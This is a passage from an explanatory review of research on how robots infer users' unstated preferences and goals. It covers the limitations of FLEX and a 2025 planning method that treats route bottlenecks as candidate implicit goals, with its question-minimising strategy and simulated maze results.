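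Those preferences suit a language model because they are common sense. The paper acknowledges that FLEX fails when preferences are personal or counterintuitive. Someone who wants coffee kept away from a laptop may not mind it near a waterproof phone, but the robot could start avoiding both. FLEX also ignores what a remark implies about weights. If the user says to stay even further from the laptop, the system recognises that the laptop matters but doesn't use the word "further".

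### Goals that seem too obvious to state

People also leave out goals that they think the robot can't avoid achieving. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou et al., 2025) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum and also wants to see the river and the city centre on the way. The tourist doesn't mention this because they don't know about the metro and assume that every route passes both places. The planner's model includes the metro, so it sends them underground and they see neither.

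Tulli and colleagues call a place a bottleneck if every possible route to the goal passes through it. The planner doesn't know exactly how the tourist pictures the city, so it considers many possible versions and collects the bottlenecks from all of them as candidates for unstated goals. It then works out which candidates a single route could include, and asks the tourist only when no single route can include them all.

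Suppose the candidates are a bridge, the main square and a cathedral, and the bridge is closed. The planner asks whether the tourist wants to cross the bridge. If so, no route will satisfy them. If not, the planner chooses a route past the square and the cathedral without asking about either. This takes one question instead of three. Tulli and colleagues prove that asking first about candidates the robot can't reach minimises the expected number of questions.

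The planner may make the tourist walk a long way to a cathedral they have no interest in, because the method treats asking one question as worse than any detour. Many people would rather answer another question. The method also finds only goals that the person thinks are unavoidable, so it wouldn't discover, for example, that the tourist dislikes crowds.

In simulated mazes on a four-by-four grid, the planner asked 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 when it asked about every candidate. On an eight-by-eight grid, it asked about 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three of the four types of maze, but no fewer in the fourth. The planner took more than five minutes on the larger grids to work out which candidates were compatible. The simulated users answered every question correctly, and Tulli and colleagues have yet to test the method with people.
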